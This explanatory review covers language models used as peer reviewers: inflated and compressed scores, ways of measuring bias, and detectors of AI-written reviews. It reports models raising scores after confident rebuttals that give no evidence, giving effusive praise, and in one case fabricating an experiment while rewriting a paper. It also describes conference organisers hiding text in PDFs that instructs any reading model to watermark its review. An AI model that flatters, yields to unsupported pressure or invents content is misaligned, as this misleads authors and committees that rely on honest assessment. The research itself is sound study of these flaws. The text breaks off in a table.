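# Positivity, sycophancy and self-preference in language models that review scientific papers

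## How language models review papers and how their bias is measured

In peer review, researchers judge one another's papers before publication. In machine learning, this happens mainly at large annual conferences, where each paper gets a few written reviews with numerical scores and a committee then accepts or rejects it. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many reviewers have used large language models (LLMs), which are trained on huge amounts of text and write prose in response to a written instruction, or prompt. Some reviewers use them to correct the grammar of a review, while others give the model the paper and submit the review it writes.

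Researchers who have tested language models as reviewers report that the models score papers too high, raise scores when authors object, respond to wording as well as substance, and favour papers written by language models. The strength of the evidence for each bias depends on which comparison the researchers made.

### From submission to decision

Most of the evidence comes from one conference, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). ICLR publishes the reviews of every paper, including rejected ones, on OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviewing. Two comparable conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, publish reviews mostly for accepted papers.

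The three conferences share a review procedure, which *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) describes. Authors submit a paper without their names on it. The conference assigns it to reviewers by expertise and preference, and it typically gets three or four reviews. The authors answer these in a rebuttal. Reviewers and authors then discuss the paper, and reviewers can read one another's assessments and change their own scores. Finally, an area chair, a more senior researcher, writes a meta-review that weighs the reviews and recommends a decision to the programme committee. On OpenReview, a changed score overwrites the old one, so the public record for past years shows only the final scores. Sharma and colleagues cite an estimate that 75 to 81% of reviews do not change.

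Reviewers at ICLR 2025 had six possible scores: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (marginally below the acceptance threshold), 6 (marginally above it), 8 (accept) and 10 (strong accept). None of these is neutral, so every reviewer has to lean toward acceptance or rejection. For ICLR 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gave its models a scale of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, on which 4 is just below the threshold and 6 just above.

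Fairly small biases matter because a typical submission scores a little below the line near 6, so a modest increase can lift it above. In the ICLR data for 2024 and 2025, human reviews of human-written papers averaged 5.12 overall and 6.47 among accepted papers. The conference accepted 3,704 of 11,672 papers in 2025. Area chairs can depart from the average score, but they give it a lot of weight. In a regression by Sharma and colleagues covering both years, one extra point of mean score multiplied a paper's odds of acceptance by about 28.

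### What an LLM reviewer reads and returns

In the experiments, an LLM reviewer is a general-purpose model given a prompt and a PDF of the paper. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Their prompt gives the model the role of an expert reviewer for a top machine learning conference, followed by the paper, the conference's reviewer guidelines and a form. The model fills in a summary, strengths, weaknesses, questions for the authors and an ethics flag. It then scores presentation, contribution and soundness from 1 to 4, gives an overall rating on the ICLR scale, and states its confidence. The prompt contains no instruction to be lenient or harsh.

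Baumann and colleagues used newer models (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and a sterner prompt, adapted from one that an experimental conference for AI-written papers used in 2025. The prompt tells the model that it is the best reviewer in the world and keeps "incredibly high standards", then lists criteria such as technical quality, clarity, significance and originality. The model can give any rating from 1.0 to 10.0, to one decimal place. Its reviews averaged 1,341 words, compared with 424 for ICLR 2026 reviews that a detector did not class as fully machine-written.

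A model in this position sees one paper in one exchange. Unlike a human reviewer, it has no other submissions to compare the paper with and no experience of how committees use the scores. Sharma and colleagues point out that the form describes an 8 only as "accept", while the community treats an 8 as the score for a very good paper. A model that follows the form's description could give more 8s than people do even if it judges the quality of every paper correctly. Any measured bias therefore depends on the prompt and the form as well as the model, and a different prompt might change it.

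### Fully generated and LLM-assisted reviews

In a fully generated review, a model writes the text and assigns the scores. In an LLM-assisted review, a person submits the review but used a model for some of the text. That person may have chosen the score beforehand or copied it from the model. Laboratory experiments produce fully generated reviews. Nobody recorded how the reviews in conference archives were written, so researchers have to guess from the prose.

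The best-known estimate of how many reviews are AI-generated concerns ICLR 2026. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Bradley Emi (2025) of Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, ran the company's classifier on the conference's public reviews. The classifier sorts text into five grades, from fully human-written through light, medium and heavy AI editing to fully AI-generated. It labeled 15,899 reviews fully AI-generated, which is 21% of the 75,800 that the conference received on 19,490 papers. It found some AI involvement in more than half of all reviews. As a check, Emi ran the same classifier on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT, and it labeled none of them fully AI-generated.

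Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) independently tested Pangram's detector in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*. They took 3,499 human reviews from 2013 to 2017 and had language models write or rework others for the same papers. The detector caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews and flagged none of the purely human ones. It also labeled as AI 3.1% of the human reviews that a model had only polished for grammar and flow. The old reviews may have been in the detector's training data, so these results could overstate its accuracy. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably includes reviews with only partial AI involvement.

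If a model had polished every ICLR 2026 review that it did not write, and the error rates from the test carried over, a rough calculation puts the true share of fully generated reviews at about 19%. Polishing alone therefore cannot explain the figure. Reviews that a model expanded from a reviewer's brief notes are harder to classify, because the judgement is partly human but the model wrote nearly all the prose. A separate check also supports the labels. Baumann and colleagues searched authors' public comments and found 58 reviews that authors had accused of being machine-written, 50 of which the detector had put in its top grade.

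Other counts measure different things, so they should not be combined into a trend. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024) estimated that models had substantially modified between 6.5% and 16.9% of the review text at four conferences in 2023 and 2024. It inferred this share from word frequencies across a whole body of reviews. Sharma and colleagues applied the method to single reviews and counted a review as LLM-assisted if the estimated share of model text in it passed 15%. By that looser standard, 15.5% of reviews at ICLR 2024 and 26.7% at ICLR 2025 were LLM-assisted.

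Saha and colleagues describe a different method, used at ICML 2026. The organisers hid white text in the PDFs that instructed any model reading the paper to put a covert watermark in its review. They caught about 1% of all reviews this way, all from reviewers who had agreed not to use an LLM. This gives a lower bound on rule-breaking among reviewers who had made that agreement, but little information about LLM use in general.

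Not all LLM use at ICLR 2026 broke the rules. In November 2025 ICLR restated its policy that reviewers who use an LLM must disclose it and remain responsible for its output. The 21% figure measures how the reviews were written, so it does not show that a fifth of the scores were wrong.

### Bias without a true score

Measuring bias in a language model's review scores requires more accurate scores to compare them with, but nobody can look up the score that a submission deserved. The usual substitute, the scores that human reviewers gave it, is very noisy.

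The NeurIPS conference examined this noise in its 2021 consistency experiment, which tested whether a different set of reviewers would change the decision on a paper. Baumann and colleagues report that roughly half of the accepted papers would have received a different decision. Their own ICLR 2026 data also show weak agreement between reviewers. Across 112,180 pairs of human reviews of the same paper, the two scores had a correlation of 0.18, where 0 means that the scores are unrelated and 1 that they rise and fall in perfect step. Later citations do not obviously settle which scores were right, because a retrospective study that Baumann and colleagues cite found no correlation between review scores and later citations among accepted papers.

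A defender of LLM reviewers can fairly ask why a model should have to match a standard this poor. Baumann and colleagues reply by distinguishing noise from bias. Human reviewers differ in training and taste, so their errors partly cancel when an area chair averages four reviews. A model's errors recur from paper to paper, and different models may share them. On a sample of 60 papers, the scores of GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correlated at 0.49, against 0.14 for pairs of human reviewers. The higher correlation could mean that the models are better judges, or that they share the same mistakes, perhaps because they have similar training data and work from the same prompt. The correlation alone cannot show which explanation is right.

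Researchers can therefore measure a model's bias relative to human reviewers of the same papers, or to the model's own score for a slightly different version of the paper. They mostly use three measurements.

### The mean gap

Write $h_i$ for the average human score of paper $i$ and $m_i$ for the model's score. The mean gap over $n$ papers is

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - h_i).$$

Here are three invented papers, with scores from two invented models:

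| Paper | Human average | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B | 5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 8.5 |

Model P scores 3, 1.5 and 0 points above the human average, and Model Q scores 1.5 points above it every time, so both have a mean gap of 1.5 points.

Comparing scores on the same papers removes a large source of error, because a model that happened to get better papers would otherwise look generous. Sharma and colleagues did a version of this with the 10,945 ICLR papers that had at least one LLM-assisted and one human review, subtracting the average human score from the average assisted score for each paper. This controls for the paper but not for the reviewer, since people who use an LLM may already be more lenient or less sure of their judgment. Only fully generated reviews isolate the model's effect, and their gap is much larger, at more than 1.5 points at ICLR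 2025.

The mean gap doesn't show whether the model or the human reviewers are right. Conference reviewers are often authors competing for the same limited places, and if that makes them too harsh, their harshness accounts for part of a positive gap. A gap of zero doesn't rule out bias either, because a model could add two points to every weak paper and subtract two from every strong one, and the errors could cancel out. Gaps from different conferences can't be compared directly because the scales differ. In 2025, the maximum score was 10 at ICLR, 6 at NeurIPS and 5 at ICML.

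### The slope

Models P and Q are plainly not the same kind of reviewer, and the slope shows the difference. It is the steepness of the straight line that best predicts the model's score from the human one:

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)(m_i - \bar m)}{\sum_i (h_i - \bar h)^2},$$

where $\bar h$ and $\bar m$ are the averages over all papers. For Model Q the slope is 1: each extra human point brings an extra model point, and subtracting 1.5 from its scores recovers the human ones exactly. For Model P it is 0.25. Four points of difference between papers A and C, which human reviewers would reject and accept, have shrunk to one, and all three papers end up at 6 or higher.

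A low slope can mean that the model's scores sit in a narrow band or that they rank the papers badly. Model P ranks its papers perfectly, so one could in principle stretch its scores back out. A model with widely spread scores in the wrong order could have the same slope, but stretching its scores would not correct the order. The correlation between the two sets of scores distinguishes these cases.

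The other caution is that noise in the human scores flattens the line whatever the model does. If two human reviewers' scores correlate at 0.18 and are equally spread out, the line that predicts one from the other has a slope of 0.18, even though both reviewers are doing the same job. Averaging four human reviews only partly solves this. An ideal model that gave each paper the average score of an unlimited number of human reviewers would still have a slope of only about 0.47 against the mean of four actual reviews, by the standard Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average.

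So a model's slope should be compared with a human slope, not with 1. Sharma and colleagues do this by setting aside one randomly chosen human review per paper and using its score to sort papers into groups by quality. Within each group, they compare the average score of the remaining human reviews with that of the LLM reviews. Noise in the set-aside review affects both slopes alike, so a flatter slope for the model is a real difference from people.

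### The paired test

The remaining measurement does without human scores. The experimenter takes a paper $x_i$, makes a copy $x_i'$ that differs in a single feature, has the same model score both, and averages the differences:

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(m(x_i') - m(x_i)\bigr).$$

The feature might be the prose style, or an added reply from the authors that contains no new evidence. Suppose a model scores four papers, then scores them again after a rewrite that leaves every experiment unchanged. If the scores change by +0.5, 0, +1 and −0.5, the mean paired difference is +0.25. Because the science is the same in both versions, the papers' unknown quality cancels out in the subtraction. This paired design is the closest the field comes to a causal experiment on reviewer bias.

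The comparison works only if the feature is the only thing that changed. An LLM told to improve a paper's writing may also invent content, and Baumann and colleagues found one rewritten paper that contained an entirely fabricated experiment. A model can also give the same paper different scores each time, so a convincing test needs many papers and, ideally, a control in which the model scores the unchanged version again. A difference in scores may also be justified. The prompt that Baumann and colleagues used lists clarity as a criterion, so a clearer paper has some claim to a higher score. To call the whole gain bias, one would have to show that the new wording was no clearer, or that human reviewers given the same two versions would have raised their scores less.

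## Inflated and compressed scores

Most language models give papers higher scores than human reviewers do, often by more than a point on a ten-point scale. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap on 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022, using GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, as the reviewer. Human scores averaged 5.70 and the model's averaged 6.86.

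Zhu and colleagues found this gap even though they had tried to prevent it. Their prompt told the model to be critical and included, for each possible score, a reference paper that had received that score from all of its human reviewers. The model was supposed to assign a score only if the new paper was better than the reference at that level. When they removed the references, the scores rose further.

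Baumann and colleagues also used a stern prompt and found larger gaps in their sample of 60 ICLR 2026 papers. Their GPT and Claude reviewers gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1, compared with 4.3 from the human reviewers.

Some of the higher scores could be deserved, because authors revise their papers after review and OpenReview usually shows the revised version, so a model may be reading a better paper than the human reviewers saw. Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, ruled this out for 50 ICLR 2026 papers by downloading them before the revised versions appeared. GPT-5 and two open-weight models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B, still scored these papers far above the human average.

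| Test | Model | Human mean | Model mean | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | 5.7 | 6.9 | 1.2 |
| Baumann and colleagues | GPT | 4.3 | 7.3 | 3.0 |
| Baumann and colleagues | Claude | 4.3 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | GPT-5 | 4.3 | 6.8 | 2.5 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Llama 4 Scout | 4.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |
| Fichtl and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-235B | 4.3 | 7.9 | 3.6 |

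ICLR changed its rating scale in 2026. A human reviewer who leans slightly toward rejection now gives a 4 instead of a 5, which lowers the human average, so the larger gaps that year aren't evidence that inflation is growing. Comparisons within one test are safer. Both reviewers in the test by Baumann and colleagues read the same papers with the same prompt, and their averages still differ by 1.2 points, which is as large as the gap that Zhu and colleagues found.

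### Weak papers gain the most

Zhu and colleagues also sorted the ICLR papers by their average human score. Among papers averaging 3.5, a clear rejection, GPT-5-mini scored 98% of them higher than the human reviewers had, by 2.48 points on average. For papers averaging 7.5, its scores were on average 0.34 points below the reviewers'. It used only four of the six ICLR scores (3, 5, 6 and 8), so it never gave a strong reject or a strong accept.

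Part of this pattern would appear with any reviewer, because noise in the human scores flattens the slope. If reviewers at ICLR 2023 agreed with one another as weakly as those at ICLR 2026, the gap for a fifth human reviewer would fall by about 2.1 points between the two groups. For GPT-5-mini it fell by 2.8. The effect of noise is probably smaller than this rough estimate, because the extra top-rated papers in the sample widen the spread of real quality. Still, the raw figures exaggerate how much the model favours weak papers.

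Sharma and colleagues avoid this problem by using a set-aside human review to sort papers into quality groups. They had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Human scores rose with the quality of the group, while GPT-4o's stayed almost entirely between 6 and 7 in every group. Its ratings for soundness, contribution and presentation were nearly as flat, and it repeatedly rated its own confidence as 4. The mean gap between GPT-4o's scores and human scores was 1.6 points for human-written papers and 0.7 points in a separate sample of accepted papers.

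LLM-assisted reviews show the same pattern, but weaker. When the held-out human score was 3 or lower, assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. For better papers, the difference disappeared. The reviewers may have lowered the model's score or not used it at all.

Zhu and colleagues say that 479 of the 500 rejected papers in their ICLR sample would have passed if the conference had relied on such scores. That figure is too high because they set the cut-off at 5.0, which is below the average human score of at least 95% of the papers accepted as posters. A 5 is still a vote to reject, so papers counted as passes even when the model's score leaned toward rejection.

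A cut-off of 6 would be fairer, and the published score distribution gives a lower bound on how many rejected papers would pass it. GPT-5-mini gave a 3 or a 5 to about 18% of the 991 ICLR papers, or roughly 180. Even if all of those were rejected papers, more than 300 of the 500 rejected papers would still have received a 6 or an 8. That bound is lower than 479, but a conference that used these scores alone would still accept most of the papers it now rejects.

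### Why subtracting a constant is not enough

Subtracting the mean gap was enough to correct the invented Model Q, whose scores were inflated but not compressed. Compression is harder to fix. Results from Fichtl and colleagues show why, because they include separate average scores for the 21 accepted and 29 rejected papers. Overall, GPT-5 scored 2.5 points too high and Qwen 3.6, so the same correction would subtract those amounts.

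| Scores | Accepted papers | Rejected papers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.9 |
| GPT-5 minus 2.5 | 4.79 | 3.91 | 0.9 |
| Qwen | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.1 |
| Qwen minus 3.6 | 4.35 | 4.26 | 0.1 |

After the subtraction, both models have about the right average. GPT-5's scores are now somewhat useful, because accepted papers score almost a point higher than rejected ones. Qwen's scores are no more useful than before, because they barely differed between papers and subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the differences. Llama's scores were slightly higher for rejected papers than for accepted ones.

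Stretching the scores instead would enlarge the noise along with the signal, and Qwen's scores contain hardly any signal. To turn Qwen's difference (0.09 before rounding) into the human difference of 1.53, one would have to multiply each score's distance from the average by 17. The standard deviation of Qwen's scores for rejected papers would then grow from 0.74 to more than 12 points on a ten-point scale.

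GPT-5's scores would need to be stretched by a factor of less than 2, and perhaps not at all. The human difference of 1.53 overstates how well human reviewers separate accepted from rejected papers, because the conference based its decisions largely on those same scores. A new human reviewer who agreed with the others only as weakly as ICLR 2026 reviewers generally do would separate the two groups by roughly 0.7 points. By that standard, GPT-5 inflates scores without compressing them. Fifty papers are too few to settle this, but inflation clearly can occur without compression.

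Telling the model to be tougher has much the same effect as subtracting a constant from its scores. Zhu and colleagues tried this on their set of ICLR papers with a prompt that described the model as the most critical member of a top programme committee and told it to assume that most submissions are mediocre or flawed.

| Score | No reference papers | Reference papers | "Most critical" reviewer |
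|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% | 7% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% | 73% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% | 7% |

The average score is 7.3 without references, 6.8 with them and 5.8 with the tough prompt. Changing the instructions can therefore move the mean gap by a point or more, and the tough prompt nearly removes the inflation. However, it also gives 73% of the papers the same score, so an area chair cannot use the scores to choose among them.

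### Praise in the text

Positivity bias also covers unearned praise in the written review. In the ICLR reviews, Fichtl and colleagues found phrases such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" and "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, 21 of 50 by Qwen and 16 of 50 by GPT-5, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. The prompt had not asked for a decision on acceptance.

As shares, these are 94%, 42% and 32% for the models and 23% for human reviewers, but the models' reviews are also much longer, which gives them more room for a stock phrase. Human reviews averaged 454 words, Llama's 1,893, Qwen's 2,579 and GPT-5's 3,447. If human reviewers wrote longer reviews and used such phrases at the same rate per word, about 66% of their reviews would contain one at Llama's length, 77% at Qwen's and 86% at GPT-5's. Only Llama's actual share is higher than this estimate. The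 estimate is crude, because a reviewer normally recommends a paper once, however long the review is, but it means the counts are strong evidence of effusive praise only for Llama.

Much of Llama's praise was also indiscriminate. Only three of its 50 reviews lacked such a phrase, so at least 26 of the 29 rejected papers received one. An area chair can learn little about a paper from a phrase that appears in nearly every review, even if some rejected papers do make significant contributions and committees sometimes make mistakes.

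GPT-5's reviews, by contrast, contained plenty of criticism. On the ICLR papers, they covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had raised, while a single human review covered 27% of those raised by the others. Most of this advantage came from the length of its reviews and disappeared when Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of criticisms. GPT-5 found 46% of the concerns classed as essential and 12% of the minor ones. Yet it scored the same papers 2.5 points above the human average. The model seems to find about as many of the faults as a person would but take fewer points off for them.

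Models seem to overlook unclear presentation. In the reviews that Zhu and colleagues compared, it made up 24% of the weaknesses human reviewers raised and 5% of those GPT-5-mini raised. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found the same tendency in nearly all of the 12 models they tested. If weak papers are more often badly written, this could be one reason they gain the most from a model's review. Neither group tested that link.

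### Agreement with human reviewers

A model could score papers too high and still rank them the way people do. Researchers disagree about how closely models' rankings match people's, and much of the disagreement comes from how they measure this.

Baumann and colleagues report a weak correlation of 0.15 between their AI reviewers' scores and human scores, but pairs of human reviewers in the same sample correlated at only 0.14. If the 0.15 compares a model's score with single human scores, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. If it compares a model's score with the average of several reviewers, which is less noisy, the models agreed with that average less than a single human reviewer would. The estimate is also imprecise, because with 60 papers the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4.

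*Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) reports a more favourable result, based on 984 papers from ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the main conferences on language processing. Overall scores there run from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. Two human reviews of the same paper correlated at 0.264. Averaged over five prompts, the open model Qwen3.6-35B reached 0.281 and GPT-5.4 reached 0.246. Each model reached about 0.38 with its best prompt.

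However, the method behind these figures favors the model. For each paper, Hatzel and colleagues correlate the model's score with the closest human reviewer's score. If two reviewers gave a paper a 2 and a 4, a model that gives it either score matches perfectly. Human reviewers aren't matched with each other this way, so 0.281 and 0.264 aren't really comparable. The rule helps the model mostly on accepted papers, which had two reviews on average, because most rejected papers had only one.

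The same authors also measured the average distance between a model's score and the mean human score. The best combination of model and prompt was off by 0.65 points, compared with 0.68 for giving every paper a 2.5. Most combinations did worse than that constant guess. A model's scores can therefore correlate fairly well with human scores and still be too inaccurate to use without adjustment.

Fichtl and colleagues found the highest correlation with the average human score, 0.62 for GPT-5. They found −0.01 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. An average over about four reviewers is less noisy than a single score, which raises the correlation for any reviewer whose scores partly track what the others are measuring. But if individual reviewers' scores correlate with one another at 0.18, a new human reviewer would reach only about 0.3 against such an average. So GPT-5 did better than a typical human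 reviewer would have, even at the low end of its confidence interval, about 0.41. It couldn't have memorised the scores, because the version they used dates from August 2025, before the ICLR 2026 reviews were written.

GPT-5 did well here, while the reviewers in the test by Baumann and colleagues did not, even though both studies used the same conference. Different yardsticks may explain part of the gap. The procedures also differed. Fichtl and colleagues gave the model the conference's reviewing guidelines and generated the review one field at a time, with each field building on the earlier ones, while Baumann and colleagues generated a whole review from a PDF. Both samples were small, and nobody has run the two procedures on the same papers to measure how much the procedure matters.

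More elaborate systems might do better still. Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, report strong alignment with human scores for a system that reads each paper several times, in increasing depth, before writing anything. They credit both the underlying model and the design. They also question whether resembling human reviewers is the right goal, and propose testing whether a system can find contradictions that researchers have planted in a paper. This test avoids the noise in human scores because the right answer is known, but it doesn't establish what score a conference should give a paper without contradictions.

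Noise within the model also limits agreement. Hatzel and colleagues ran four open models three times on each paper with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, at least one run gave a different score from the others, and for 22.1% the scores were more than half a point apart on a scale four points long. Averages over all the papers hardly changed between runs, so a benchmark can look stable even when the score an author receives depends on which run the reviewer submitted.

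Baumann and colleagues compared real reviews of 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers, each with at least one human review and at least one that the detector classed as fully AI-generated. When they picked one accepted and one rejected paper at random, the accepted paper had the higher average score 82% of the time using human scores and 71% using AI scores. Guessing would give 50%.

This test somewhat favours the human reviewers. Only about a fifth of the reviews at ICLR 2026 were AI-generated, so the human average usually combined several reviews, while the AI average often consisted of one. The human average was therefore less noisy and had more influence on the decision it was used to predict. Some of the 11-point difference probably reflects worse judgement by the models, but this test can't show how much. Comparing one human review with one AI review of each paper could.

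### When models are harsher than people

Some models give papers lower scores than human reviewers do. Li and colleagues ran 12 models with the same prompt on 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025. Most gave higher scores than the human reviewers, and Llama-3.3-70B's were 1.5 to 2.4 points higher, depending on the conference. But GPT-5.4's scores were 0.45 points lower than the human reviewers' on the ICLR 2023 papers and 0.54 lower on the ICLR 2025 papers. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini gave lower scores than the human reviewers at all three conferences.

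The choice of papers may explain part of this. Li and colleagues drew their ICLR 2025 papers evenly from oral presentations, spotlights, posters and rejections, so about three quarters of the sample had been accepted, compared with about a third of actual submissions. A model that gave every paper a 6 would look harsh on accepted ICLR papers, whose human average is above 6, and generous on submissions as a whole, whose average is below 6. A negative gap in a sample of mostly strong papers can therefore hide inflated scores for weak ones.

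That can't explain the differences between models, because they all read the same papers. Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-5.4 were more than two points apart on the ICLR 2025 sample. Hatzel and colleagues provide some independent support for a real difference. In their data, Llama-3.3-70B was much further from the human scores on rejected papers than on accepted ones (1.52 points against 0.88), as one would expect from a model that overrates weak papers. GPT-5.4 was closer to the human scores on rejected papers (0.63 points) than on accepted ones (0.82).

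Some newer models still inflate scores. GPT-5 and the GPT reviewer used by Baumann and colleagues were newer than Llama-3.3-70B and inflated scores by 2.5 and 3.0 points, though on different papers and with different prompts. The models in these score comparisons range from GPT-4o in 2024 to GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-35B in the first half of 2026. Models released since then may not behave like any of these.

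The clearest counterexample to general leniency comes from Sharma and colleagues, who had GPT-4o write meta-reviews as well as reviews. They picked 300 ICLR 2025 papers at random and dropped 70 that had no meta-review because they had been withdrawn. For each of the other 230, they gave GPT-4o all the paper's reviews and an explanation of the rating scales, and took an accept or reject decision from the meta-review it wrote. GPT-4o accepted 44 papers (19.1%), while the conference had accepted 107 (46.5%).

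The model that gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7 as a reviewer accepted only 44 of the 107 papers that the conference accepted. It accepted none that the conference rejected, so its errors all went in one direction. It recognised the safest papers and rejected the borderline ones, as if its threshold for acceptance were too high.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that a literal reading of the form's plain label for an 8, which could push up a model's scores as a reviewer, may also explain this harshness. A meta-reviewer who reads the label this way would look for 8s before accepting anything, but would find mostly 5s and 6s, which the form describes as marginal. Human area chairs know that many accepted papers have scores like these.

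Another possible explanation is that the model reads different material in the two jobs. As a reviewer, it reads a paper written to sound convincing and has to find the faults itself. As a meta-reviewer, it reads several pages of criticism by people who have already found them. If the model tends to adopt the tone of whatever it reads, it would be lenient as a reviewer and severe as a meta-reviewer.

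The experiment doesn't separate these explanations, but giving the model the same human reviews with the scores removed could. If misread labels are the cause, its acceptance rate should move closer to the conference's. If the criticism itself is the cause, the rate should stay low. Either way, a general tendency to be lenient would have produced too many acceptances as well as high scores, but GPT-4o accepted fewer than half as many papers as the conference did.

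## Raising scores after author rebuttals

Raising a score after a rebuttal may be reasonable, because a rebuttal can correct a misreading or report an experiment the reviewer asked for. A reviewer who raises the score only because the authors objected is showing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or please them at the cost of accuracy.

*When AI reviews science* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two language models with rebuttals that contained no evidence. The models raised their scores for most papers and lowered them for none.

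### Confident rebuttals without evidence

Wang and colleagues took 100 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, drawing 25 at random from each of four groups: rejected papers, posters, and the two more selective acceptance formats, spotlights and orals. They converted the PDFs to text and removed everything that could identify the authors. Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's GPT 5.1 reviewed each paper and scored it from 0 to 10.

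Each model reviewed the paper and gave it a score. A program then generated a rebuttal that contradicted the review's criticisms in a confident, authoritative tone but added no new evidence. After reading the rebuttal, the model scored the paper again.

Gemini's scores rose by 0.42 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.48) and GPT's by 0.65 (0.58 to 0.71). Scores rose about as much for rejected papers as for papers accepted for oral presentation.

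Wang and colleagues report in their text that scores rose for 81% of papers, and in a figure caption that they rose in 89% of cases. Both figures could be right if a case is one paper scored by one model and the 81% counts only papers whose scores rose with both models. Then 178 of the 200 scores rose, including both scores for 81 papers, which is arithmetically possible. They don't say that they counted this way, but either figure is a large majority.

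The typical rise was modest, at about 0.6 points (the average divided by the share that rose). In another of their experiments, a sentence saying that the paper came from a little-known institution lowered scores by 0.72 points on average.

Even so, the rebuttals may have raised scores more than real revisions do. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), LLM reviewers rescored rejected papers after a revision based on their reviews. The average score rose by 0.36 points for 35 human-written papers and by 0.30 for 22 papers written by a language model. Some of that gain probably came from noise, because papers with an unluckily low first score tend to score higher the second time. The models and papers differed from those in the rebuttal experiment, so the comparison is rough.

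### Other reasons for a higher score

Wang and colleagues report only one comparison for this experiment, between the first score and the score after an evidence-free rebuttal. They do not report second scores given without a rebuttal, or scores after rebuttals that answered the criticism. Without these controls, the scores could have risen for other reasons.

Random variation cannot explain these rises. Hatzel and colleagues found that a model can give the same paper different scores on different runs, but chance would lower scores about as often as it raised them, so eighty or more rises with no falls would be practically impossible. Some newer models also seem fairly stable when they repeat a task. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested versions of Claude Opus and Gemini as reviewers, and rerunning the same version changed the verdict on zero to five papers.

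The request for a second score is harder to rule out as a cause. A model may treat the request as a sign that its first score was wrong. If so, a neutral message asking it to check its review might also raise the score, and the rebuttal would account for only part of the increase.

Research on repeated reviewing gives little support to this explanation. In *More Rounds, More Noise* (2026), a second round of review made a model's reviews worse whatever information came with it. When the model received a conversation about the work, it sometimes criticised the answers instead of the work itself. Such criticism would be more likely to lower a score than to raise it. But the task was to find errors, so this doesn't settle how a second request affects a score.

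*DRPG (Decompose, Retrieve, Plan, Generate)* (2026) tests a system of the same name that writes rebuttals. A judge model scored rebuttals over three rounds of discussion. Scores for DRPG's rebuttals kept rising, while those for simpler systems levelled off after the first round. This is some evidence that the content of a rebuttal matters, because extra rounds alone would have kept raising every system's scores. However, DRPG's later rebuttals could have contained better arguments or just more persuasive ones, and the judge's scores don't distinguish between the two.

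Some of the rises could also have been deserved. LLM reviewers make mistakes, and an author who says that a criticism is wrong is sometimes right. A careful reviewer would then reread the paper and might find the answer there, even if the rebuttal didn't point to it. But rereading should raise some scores and leave others unchanged, or lower them if it turned up a new problem. Scores rose for more than 80% of papers, in every quality group, which looks more like a general willingness to give way.

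Before these experiments, *AgentReview* (2024) simulated a conference in which LLM agents took all the roles. Removing the rebuttal and the discussion that followed had little effect on which papers the simulated conference accepted. One explanation the paper offers is that reviewers stay close to their first impression, which conflicts with what Wang and colleagues found. Another is that all papers gain from the rebuttal phase, so their ranking hardly changes. The second explanation fits both results, because a conference that accepts a fixed share of papers would make the same decisions if every score rose by half a point.

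### Comparing sound and empty rebuttals

A reviewer should respond to a good rebuttal and ignore an empty one, so the quantity that matters most is the difference between the two responses. Write $m_i$ for the model's first score for paper $i$, $m_i^{\text{sound}}$ for its score after a rebuttal that really answers the criticism, and $m_i^{\text{empty}}$ for its score after an evidence-free one. The difference is

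$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(m_i^{\text{sound}} - m_i\bigr) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(m_i^{\text{empty}} - m_i\bigr).$$

Suppose three models each give a set of papers an average score of 5, and their criticisms are mistaken. Sound rebuttals cite the passages that prove the mistakes, while empty rebuttals contain only the claim that the reviewer is wrong.

| Model | First score | After empty rebuttal | After sound rebuttal | $R$ |
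|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 5.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 0 |
| K | 5.0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 1.5 |
| L | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |

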